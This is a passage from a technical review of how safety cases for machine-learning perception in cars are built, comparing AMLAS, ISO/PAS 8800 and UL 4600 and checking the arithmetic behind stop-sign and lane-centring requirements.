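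Comparing the pedestrian detector with an existing system could also be useful, even though its test images have labels. A carmaker could argue that the new detector misses no more people than the one in its current model. That gives the developers a threshold, but the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that the current detector is safe enough and that the two cars will drive in similar conditions.

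### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a team requires its detector to find 95% of pedestrians, but it finds only 90%. AMLAS is iterative, and Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to reconsider the requirements when verification fails. The team could lower the requirement to 90%, run the same test and complete every pattern. This is legitimate if a new analysis of the car shows that 90% is safe. If the team chose 90% only because the detector achieved it, the safety case will have the same structure as a legitimate one, with evidence in the same places.

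The patterns offer some protection because they separate the claim that the model meets its requirements from the claim that the requirements are valid. The team therefore has to justify the new number, and an assessor knows where to look for the justification. In an ordinary compliance table, the change might go unnoticed. But the patterns don't specify how to decide whether the justification is good enough, and if it consists of an expert review, much depends on who the experts are.

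Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave acceptable risk to the wider safety process, and suggest deriving the criteria from an existing system, standards, or experts and users who know the context. This is reasonable because the acceptable error rate depends on the car, but it means the most disputed number comes from outside AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues still list two closely related problems as open: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, and how to justify the desired properties of the data in terms of safety.

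Links to a particular standard are also left to the user. Although SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448, they organised the safety case by AMLAS artefacts, so an assessor who works through the standard has to find the relevant evidence for each clause. For the imaginary detector, developers could start linking AMLAS to Part 6 of ISO 26262 like this:

| Part 6 | Closest AMLAS claim | What developers still have to argue |
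|---|---|---|
| Clause 5: the development environment is suitable | The development process is appropriate for the ML requirements | The training software and hardware work correctly |
| Clause 6: the software safety requirements are consistent with the technical safety concept | The ML requirements are a valid translation of the component's requirements | A model that reaches the required score behaves as the concept assumes |
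| 9.4.5 (2011 edition): the test cases are complete and show no unintended functionality | The verification data are sufficient for the intent of the requirement | The data would expose a model that relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing |
| No counterpart | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | The chosen data properties are enough for safety |

None of the first three claims satisfies its clause by itself. The last claim is optional in a conformance argument but necessary in a safety argument, because the other claims depend on test results that wrong labels in the verification data would make unreliable.

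## How does ISO/PAS 8800 connect its objectives to an argument?

AMLAS leaves developers to link their argument about a trained model to the clauses of a standard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, contains clauses written with trained models in mind. It covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement than a full International Standard and can therefore be published sooner.

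ISO/PAS 8800 explains in its introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for a standard to specify which process steps or product characteristics make the remaining risk low enough. The specification concentrates instead on helping each project write its own assurance argument. A team that follows it therefore has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than infer this from rigour alone as it could under ISO 26262.

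### An argument with its own clause

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but ISO/PAS 8800 gives the argument a whole clause, with its own objectives, requirements and work products. Clause 8 also has guidance on categories of evidence, on the role of numerical targets and on evaluating the finished argument. Jama Software (2025), which sells tools for managing requirements, lists Clauses 7 to 15 as the normative ones, meaning that they contain requirements as well as advice. For the imaginary pedestrian detector, they might apply like this:

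| Clause | Subject | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI safety management | A plan for repeated rounds of training and testing |
| 8 | Assurance arguments | The argument that the detector is safe enough for its role |
| 9 | Deriving AI safety requirements | A limit on missed pedestrians at dusk |
| 10 | Choice of AI technology and design measures | The type of network, and a monitor for unfamiliar images |
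| 11 | Data | A requirement for images of people in wheelchairs |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Tests on unseen images, then in the car |
| 13 | Safety analysis | A search for the reasons why the detector misses people |
| 14 | Measures during operation | Collecting missed detections from cars on the road |
| 15 | Confidence in frameworks and tools | Evidence that the training software works correctly |

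An annex contains an example argument that developers do not have to follow. In the draft that ISO prepared in August 2024, the annex has an argument pattern for supervised learning and examples of assurance claim points. An assurance claim point marks one element of the argument diagram, such as an assumption, a step of reasoning or an item of evidence, and links it to a separate argument for trusting it. In the detector's argument, developers could attach one to the test report Sn1 and claim that the labels were accurate and the recorded drives were representative. Another annex compares Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki did for Part 6.

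### Links that need a reason

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the traceability requirements and applies them to a road-sign detector. BSI published the use case, and Hawkins co-developed AMLAS.

Under Clause 9, developers can trace a refined AI safety requirement to a higher-level source or to a cause of failure it addresses. The source may be a safety requirement for the whole AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario. As an example of tracing to a cause, a limit on missed pedestrians at dusk could trace to poor light as a triggering condition. Either way, developers must go beyond a cross-reference and justify why the refined requirement is reasonable for its purpose.

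*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists varied sources of requirements, including functional insufficiencies found during operation. A missed pedestrian on a real road can therefore lead to a new requirement years after the first release.

Clause 11 extends the chain to data by requiring traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. Developers must also analyse how shortcomings in the dataset could lead to violations of the safety requirements, and this analysis provides much of the justification for each link. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes methods for deriving dataset requirements in this way, but warns that datasets change quickly and that safety analysis has to keep pace.

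If the AI system does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the team must report this back to the people who develop the rest of the vehicle. They can then add another safeguard or restrict where the car drives.

### Dividing the work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standards. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system, and it addresses functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448 with a model of how errors arise in AI systems. Hazard analysis is still done under the vehicle-level standards. A team building the pedestrian detector would therefore take its safety goals and ASILs from ISO 26262, analyse a dangerous encounter at dusk under ISO 21448, and use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive what the network and its training images must achieve.

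Not every AI system needs all three standards. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers but ISO 21448 does not. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers a similar case, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors. For some simple AI technologies, ISO considers ISO 26262 alone sufficient. Self-driving cars need more guidance, and an annex of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

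### The stop-sign case

Hawkins's system is the camera channel of a self-driving vehicle for UK roads. Software first cleans up each camera frame and may reject one that is too dark or noisy. A neural network then draws boxes around road signs and labels them. An object database combines the results with other information, and a decision component uses the database to control the car. The case covers only errors from functional insufficiencies, on the assumption that hardware faults are handled separately.

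The system safety process gives the ML component three safety requirements:

- SR1: it correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, it falsely detects one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

At the end of each stage, Hawkins adds a fragment to the assurance argument. Five fragments together make up the argument for the component. A shortened version of the chain looks like this, with claims worded for illustration:

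| Objective | Work product | Content in the case | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 9: specify AI safety requirements sufficient for AI safety | AI safety requirements | SR1, SR2 and SR3 | A component that meets these requirements is safe enough for this vehicle |
| The same, refined during design under Clause 10 | ML safety requirements | MLR1: mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90; MLR2: the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions | A model that meets MLR1 and MLR2 also meets SR1 to SR3 |
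| Clause 11: identify and counter dataset insufficiencies | Dataset requirements and evidence | DR1 to DR5, on relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | The data are good enough to develop and test the model |
| Clause 12: verify that the AI system fulfils its requirements | Verification report | mAP of 0.90 or more up to a haze level of 0.5 | The model meets MLR1 and MLR2 |

Every row has a work product and every requirement has a source, so an assessor checking only for missing links would find little wrong, but the reasons for the links are much less satisfactory.

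### From missed signs to frames

SR1 starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the expected number of stop signs over that distance gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then decides how many frames with a detected sign the decision component needs, and the braking distance determines how early it needs them.

Neither Hawkins nor ISO 26262 gives values for these steps, so a reader cannot check that they lead to 95%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 more broadly for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, that assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

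The change of unit from signs to frames is also risky. A car at 60 km/h covers 80 metres in 4.8 seconds, so a camera at 30 frames a second records each sign 144 times on the approach. A detector that misses each sign in about seven of those frames would satisfy SR1 and probably do no harm. Another detector could find 950 of 1,000 signs in every frame and never find the other 50, perhaps because a branch hides part of each one. It would also detect signs in 95% of frames, but the car might drive past 50 stop signs.

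The wording of SR2, that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", is also a problem. Hawkins presumably means that more than 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections. Taken literally, the sentence would permit false detections in 98% of frames, and a tester might also read the 99% as the network's confidence. Even the sensible reading permits up to 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames a second, so the object database has to discard nearly all of them.

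### One score for three requirements

MLR1 replaces SR1, SR2 and SR3 with a single threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90. Hawkins argues that mAP combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes, and that a suitable limit represents an acceptable trade-off between them. But the safety requirements do not permit a trade-off, because the component has to meet all three. High precision does not make up for a sign in the wrong place. The link between MLR1 and the safety requirements is therefore sound only if every model that scores 0.90 or more satisfies each of them.

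As with the pedestrian detector, a model that never gives a false alarm but finds signs in only 90% of frames can score exactly 0.90 and still fail SR1.

SR2 can fail even at a nearly perfect score. Imagine a test set with 1,000 frames that contain a stop sign and 1,000 that do not. The model finds 900 of the signs with high confidence. Next in order of confidence come 20 false detections, each in a different empty frame, and then the remaining 100 signs. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and stays near 0.98 after that, so

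AP ≈ 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.998.

To find 95% of the signs, the developers have to set the threshold low enough to let in all 20 false detections, a rate of 2%. If they raise it enough to exclude those, the model finds only 90% of the signs. No threshold satisfies both SR1 and SR2, although the score is far above 0.90.

For SR3, Hawkins justifies the limit on box accuracy in the same backwards way as Paterson and colleagues. A box with an almost perfect score can still violate SR3. With a typical wide-angle camera, a sign 75 centimetres tall might appear 14 pixels tall at 80 metres. If the model's box is one pixel too short, it still overlaps the correct box by 13/14, or 93%, which most versions of the score count as correct. But a system that calculates distance from the height of the box would place the sign at 80 × 14/13, or about 86 metres, an error five times the limit in SR3.

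Averaging the score over all 43 classes of sign in the team's dataset could also hide a failure, because a model that never recognised a stop sign could still score 42/43, or 0.98. MLR1 is about detecting a stop sign, so the team should calculate the score for that class alone.

Hawkins warns that using a composite score requires understanding how it reflects the separate measures, and Clause 9 requires a justification for the refined requirement. A strict assessor could therefore reject MLR1 under the specification itself. The problem is easy to fix, because the same test run can supply the detection rate, the false-detection rate and the position error at the threshold the car will use. Average precision would still help in comparing models during development.

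### Rare signs and German roads

The data requirements have similar gaps. DR4 requires an equal number of samples of each road sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations. Hawkins's dataset has too few images of the warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the team merges those signs into one class. Suppose ten such signs, including the deer sign, have 100 images each and every other sign has 1,000. After the merger every class has 1,000 images, but DR4 is still unmet because it applies to individual signs, and the deer sign still has only 100.

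Merging may be safe if the car reacts the same way to a deer sign and a toad sign. In that case the developers should change DR4 to require equal numbers for each class and record why the distinction doesn't matter. Otherwise they will have recorded the requirement as met after changing its meaning. The British regulations also define several hundred signs, far more than the 43 classes in the dataset, so merging a few classes could not have been enough.

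The images come from Germany. To satisfy DR2, which permits only signs found on UK roads, the team removes irrelevant German signs, but this cannot supply any missing British signs. For DR1, which requires images representative of the vehicle's own camera, the evidence is that that camera and the one used for the images have comparable performance and the same resolution. In a note on DR1, Hawkins adds that the images should reflect where the camera is mounted, which the evidence does not cover.

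German images could support a narrow claim about stop signs, which are red octagons with the word STOP in both countries. They give weaker support to a claim about British roads. British cars drive on the other side of the road, so signs tend to appear in a different part of the frame, and the objects a model might mistake for signs also differ. Testing on images from British roads would be the simplest way to settle the matter, but Hawkins describes the German images as the source of all the datasets.

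The dataset is also too small to cover every combination of conditions for every sign. It has 52,000 images, but 1,728 combinations across 43 classes make 74,304 cases. Some combinations are impossible, and the team adds synthetic images, but a single image of a sign in a particular kind of weather would prove very little anyway. The numbers of images and classes closely match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of cropped pictures of signs, although Hawkins does not name the source. If that is the dataset, it contains no empty road scenes with which to test SR2.

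To save time, the team starts with weights from a network in an autonomous truck. Hawkins argues that the driving scenes are similar enough for this to work. However, the truck's training images influenced the new model, and the data requirements, DR1 to DR5, do not apply to them. If some of those images were also in the verification data, the test would no longer be independent.

### How much fog is a haze level of 0.5?

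For verification, people who took no part in development assemble a dataset with extra images at the extremes of each condition. Fog is particularly difficult for the vehicle's camera, so Hawkins wants to show that the component spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and presents this as a way of satisfying MLR2.

MLR2 contains no such comparison. It only requires the score of 0.90 to hold across the stated conditions, and SR1, SR2 and SR3 don't mention human drivers either. The idea may come from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the case does not cite it. There is also no evidence for the comparison. A mAP of 0.90 does not support it, because nobody has measured what a human driver would score. The team would need to show drivers the same foggy scenes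 and count the signs they missed.

The model passes the test up to a haze level of 0.5, but MLR2 lists fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins gives no scale relating those words to haze levels. The model passes if "high" means 0.4 but fails if it means 0.8, in which case the evidence contradicts the claim it is meant to support.

A rough conversion is possible if the haze level h is the share of the image's contrast that the haze removes. In real fog, this share grows with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, the haze level for a sign at distance d is

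h = 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign at 80 metres | Haze level for a sign at 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 350 metres | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 200 metres | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100 metres | 0.91 | 0.70 |

On this assumption, the test covers a sign at 80 metres only in fairly light fog, with visibility of about 350 metres or more. When visibility is 100 metres, the test covers a sign only within about 23 metres. A car braking gently from 60 km/h needs roughly twice that distance to stop, so it would have to slow down before it could detect the sign.

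The fog in the test is artificial, and the team also used simple mathematical models of fog to fill gaps in the dataset. If both sets of images came from the same formula, the model may have learned to handle that formula rather than real fog. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists independence among the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, and sharing a formula would weaken it. Testing the model on a few hundred photographs taken in real fog would be a useful check. It is also unclear whether DeepCert, the verification method, suits this component, because its developers presented it for image classifiers and this component has to find signs as well as classify them.

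ISO/PAS 8800 provides for a result like this. If the required fog range extends beyond 0.5, the model meets MLR2 for only part of its input space, and the team has to report that to the vehicle's developers. The obvious response, which Hawkins mentions in the summary, is to limit the vehicle to a certain level of fog. The case covers only one round of a process that would normally have many, and it ends before the component is in a car. Validation of the integrated system, the first test of whether the car misses signs, comes later.

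### UL 4600 and the contents of a safety case

UL 4600 approaches the same problem differently, by specifying what a safety case has to address, including risk assessment, other road users, machine learning, maintenance and the tools used in development. It does not prescribe a development process or design. It includes long lists of prompts to help developers notice hazards and pitfalls they may have overlooked. UL first published the standard in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving vehicles. It would suit Hawkins's vehicle but not the imaginary pedestrian detector, which assists a driver.

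The prompts have four grades, which determine how much freedom the developers have:

- Mandatory items must appear in every safety case.
- Required items must appear too, unless they are inherently incompatible with the product.
- Developers may leave out highly recommended items if they give a reason.
- Recommended items are optional.

Conformance to UL 4600 is assessed mainly through the safety case. Developers audit their own work, and an independent assessor then checks whether the safety case covers the necessary items with acceptable arguments and evidence. The assessor may work for the same company if sufficiently independent of the project. Because UL 4600 sets no permissible accident rate and has no standard driving test, conformance means that an assessor has accepted the argument, and it depends heavily on the assessor's competence.

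The standard also expects safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the stop-sign detector, one indicator could be the number of stop signs missed per 1,000 miles of actual driving. That would test the original safety target directly, without relying on frames and mAP, but it would reveal some errors only after the cars were on the road.

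Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare how standards cover the known weaknesses of neural networks. They credit UL 4600, but not ISO/PAS 8800, with covering explainability. This seems a little harsh, because the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes heat maps and interpretable internal features among the possible measures in an annex, though this is weaker than requiring them.

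In the stop-sign case, the prompts in UL 4600 would be good for exposing an omitted subject, such as the training data behind reused weights. ISO/PAS 8800 would be better for challenging MLR1, because it requires a justification for each refined requirement. With either document, someone has to judge whether the reasons given are sound.

### The successor and the new case studies

ISO is already replacing the specification. It marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, and ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts that day. Both parts would also have been Publicly Available Specifications, but ISO dropped that plan. On 3 March it received a proposal to make Part 2 a full International Standard, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* shows that the earlier version was abandoned on 16 March.

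On 7 October 2026, the committee registered Parts 1 and 2 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as new projects. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, independent of any particular technology or application. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning, and give application examples. Registration is an early stage, so publication is probably years away. If the committee moves the dataset requirements to a later part, developers will have to revise any links that refer to Clause 11.

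The structure can accommodate newer kinds of AI, but the current text covers them only thinly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and constructs a GSN argument about delayed steering. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system's behaviour agrees with what people want.

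More worked examples are also being developed. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists 2 June 2026 as the start date for a technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25016, and BSI has invited comments on the proposal. The same working group started a companion report that day, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Technical reports provide information and don't set requirements, but an example that gave the permissible number of missed signs and converted haze levels to metres of visibility would be more useful than another chain without those values.

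The project led by Chinese and American experts has a related aim. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, existing international standards on AI safety in vehicles provide general principles but no detailed rules for applying them. The new standard is meant to turn such principles into measurable criteria, with requirements for model design, datasets and hardware. The report gives no project number, so it is unclear whether this will become one of the later parts of ISO 8800 or a separate standard that developers have to link to it.

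## Can a safety goal be traced down to a model metric?

The stop-sign case did not link the permissible number of missed signs to the score the model had to reach. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers at every level for another function, automated lane centring. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers. The car drives on an American highway at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h).

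| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in lateral position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from earlier markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
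| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| ML model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below 0.66 metres |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The component is allowed fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. If the camera takes 100 frames a second, this limit matches the 0.94 seconds, and 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

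The 94-frame limit counts frames in which the model correctly finds nothing as well as those in which it misses a marking, because the tracker has to extrapolate in either case. Even a perfect model will therefore break the limit if the paint has worn away for 30 metres. That part of the requirement is about the road and belongs in the ODD.

### What a requirement has to state

In a conventional format, the requirement on the lane detector might be that it outputs the detected lane positions whenever markings are visible. This leaves out how accurate the positions must be and how often, or for how long, they may be wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a template with a slot for each of these. For the lane detector, developers could fill it in like this:

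- Context: a motorway in sunshine.
- Condition: lane markings are present.
- Metric: the error in lateral position.
- Relation and acceptance criterion: at most 0.66 metres.
- Input number: the error may exceed this for no more than 143 consecutive frames.
- Probability of failure: below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- Confidence: how certain the developers must be that all this holds.

The input number is the most useful addition because, unlike the stop-sign requirement of 95% of frames, it separates brief losses from lasting ones.

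### Dividing the operational design domain

The context slot refers to a partial operational domain (POD), a subset of the ODD. Developers start with one POD, such as a motorway in sunshine, and create others by changing at least one attribute, such as sun to rain. They continue until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model. If they decide an attribute is irrelevant, as air temperature may be, they tag it and keep it in the ODD description so a reviewer can question the decision. Each performance requirement lists the PODs in which it must hold.

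Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that a single metric value for the whole ODD can hide poor performance in some conditions. Their object detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in a set of road images and 65% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector would meet a 60% recall requirement on the full dataset and probably fail it in fog, though 22 people are too few to measure recall there precisely.

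The number of PODs can grow quickly. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list ways a car's camera can degrade, such as a scratched lens or a loose mounting, and sort them into five groups. Combining the conditions within each group gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Combining them across groups as well, so that a scratched lens can coincide with poor light, gives about 80 million. They leave deciding which to test first to future work.

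### Where does 0.027 come from?

The most important calculation in the lane-centring study converts a limit on long runs of errors into a limit on the error rate for single frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume errors tend to persist, and model this with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. From these values they derive a limit of 0.027 on the single-frame error rate.

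The obvious reading does not give that result. A factor of 1.05 applied 143 times multiplies a rate by about 1,070, so the initial rate would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³. The published number does appear if the probability of an error in each successive frame is 1.05 times that in the frame before, and all 143 probabilities are multiplied together:

0.027 × (0.027 × 1.05) × (0.027 × 1.05²) × … × (0.027 × 1.05¹⁴²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

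They probably did this, but the later terms cannot be probabilities, because they exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards and the last is more than 27. With the terms capped at 1, the same budget allows an initial error rate of about 0.24, so the mistake makes the limit stricter than the model requires.

The model still greatly underestimates how likely errors are to persist from one frame to the next. It implies that after one wrong frame, the chance of an error in the next rises only from 2.7% to 2.8%. The car moves 31 centimetres between frames, so the two images are almost the same. If the network has just missed a worn marking, it will very likely miss it again.

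The budgets also use different units. An hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each has a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹.

### From 0.027 to the final metrics

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, where accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. The final requirement is an accuracy of only 0.889, which permits an error rate of 0.111, about four times the derived limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the limit against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation, but they give no calculation. As with AMLAS, lowering a threshold after testing needs a new safety analysis. With the terms capped at 1, an error rate of 0.111 would satisfy their growth model, but they do not make that argument.

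They then go back to 0.027 to derive recall and precision. They also limit the share of frames without a detection to 0.798. At that rate, the probability of 94 independent frames in a row having no detection is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (0.798⁹⁴). This limit therefore assumes that frames are independent, while the 143-frame limit assumes that errors reinforce each other. If the 143-frame limit also assumed independence, the detector could be wrong in 86% of frames.

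The recall and precision thresholds do not guarantee the derived error limit of 0.027 either. On a motorway with markings in every frame, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an error rate of about 9.4%, more than three times the limit. It would still just meet both thresholds and satisfy the accuracy requirement. A recall of 0.910 keeps missed markings below 2.7% of frames only if markings are present in at most 30% of frames.

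The last metric has the wrong unit, because the mean of squared distances is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows, so the limit should be 0.66², or about 0.44 m². Even that limit would control only the average. An error of 2 metres for 143 frames could send the car out of its lane but would add less than 0.002 m² to the average over an hour.

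A reader can find these problems because Shahbeigi and colleagues justified every link in writing. Their traceability table connects each model requirement to a component requirement, and from there to perception and system requirements, with a reference to the paragraph that explains each step. One reference, for the accuracy threshold, seems to point to the wrong subsection.

They acknowledge that much is unfinished. The numbers apply to a single POD, and they left the full derivations, the confidence slot and the dataset requirements to later papers, which do not appear to have come out by December 2026. They also exclude systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do, from the probability calculation. Developers must eliminate these failures, and must repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation. Most networks could not meet this standard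 if it were taken literally, because a trained network that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same image, which makes every failed test reproducible.

### When errors come in runs

How errors cluster matters far more than the exact error rate. Suppose 2.7% of frames are wrong, and the frame after a wrong one is also wrong with probability c. The probability that a given frame and the next 142 are all wrong is then 0.027 × c¹⁴².

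| Chance that the next frame is also wrong (c) | Average length of a run of errors | Probability of 143 wrong frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (independent frames) | 1 frame | 10⁻²²⁴ |
| 88.3% | 8.5 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 95% | 20 frames | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 100 frames | 0.0065 |
| 100% (fully correlated frames) | No end | 0.027 |

All five detectors have the same accuracy. The budget holds only if runs of errors average less than a tenth of a second, or about 2.6 metres of road. Stretches of worn paint, glare and shadow are often much longer than that.

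The imaginary pedestrian detector relies on a similar assumption, that false detections in successive images are independent. Under that assumption, if one image in 1,000 contains a false detection, the probability of five in a row is 10⁻¹⁵, so the five-image rule removes practically all false detections. But a life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus can stay in view for hundreds of images, and the rule does not remove the repeated false detections such a picture causes.

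Simulations also suggest that developers should measure how long errors last. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short enough. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that how long a perception error persisted was directly related to its effect on safety.

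### Other derivations

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a safety-case template in which an explicit formula connects errors in single frames to crashes. In their example, a car at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, with a lidar (laser) detector that produces ten frames a second. The tracker forgets the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and another five frames without braking can then cause a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. If each frame has an independent miss probability p, the chance of this is at most

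Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55.

In ordinary scenes, the upper limit on p is 0.067 and the result is about 10⁻⁵. The detector missed the car slightly less often in crowded scenes, but the test had only 67 frames of them, so the upper limit on p is 0.110 and the result is 2 × 10⁻³. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. This is a good argument for formal traceability, because it lets the team see that more images of crowded scenes would improve the estimate most.

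After allowing for how often the car meets a stopped car, they get an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that permits about one crash every 125 hours. The true rate should be much lower, because they deliberately assume the worst in several places, including a stopped car at every junction.

The assumption that misses are independent has the opposite effect and can make the estimated risk too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. If the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000, that alone adds 10⁻³ to the chance of a hazardous run of misses, which is ten times their total for all scenes.

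*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that only 19.9% of serious perception errors in highway driving can lead to a vehicle failure, because the others occur when nothing dangerous is nearby. This lowers the risk by a factor of five, a small change compared with the effect of correlation.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The probability of missing a sign must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. If the images are independent and the miss rate is 0.1 per image, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within this limit. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9.

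This arithmetic is correct, and Pai states that successive images are not independent. He argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them without assuming independence. But a model that detects 90% of signs in every image and never detects the other 10% has a recall of 0.9, and it misses signs 500 times as often as Pai's original limit allows. The recall requirement is useful only alongside that limit, which developers have to test on whole approaches to signs.

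Another approach divides the acceptable risk among several components. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that ISO 21448 gives little quantitative guidance. They derive limits for perception from the acceptable risk and divide them among components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member of a group a share based on its average contribution.

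### How much independent evidence is there?

Correlation also reduces the value of test data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured this with lidar detectors on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Their detectors rejected uncertain detections to keep the share of false ones below a limit. They tested whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still met the limit in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. When they treated each continuous recording as one unit, only 5 were.

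They also give the minimum number of independent units needed to show that an error rate is below a limit α:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where δ is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. This minimum assumes that no errors occur. For a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold with δ = 0.05 takes at least 299 recordings, and testing it under their stricter criterion takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has 150. Developers who divide the ODD into PODs need enough recordings for each one.

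For lane centring with δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 640 million independent hours of driving without a failure to test the perception budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour directly. Showing that the error rate per frame is below 0.027 takes only 110 independent frames without an error, but the link from that rate to the hourly budget then depends heavily on the assumption about how errors cluster.

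Developers can test part of that assumption by recording how long each run of errors lasts and what caused it. For example, 299 independent stretches of road without a 143-frame run would show that such runs occur on fewer than 1% of similar stretches, which is still far from meeting the budget. Adding another source of lane position, such as a detailed map with satellite positioning, could reduce the remaining risk, but developers would then need evidence that the second source does not fail in the same places as the camera.

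## How do aviation and rail handle the same problem?

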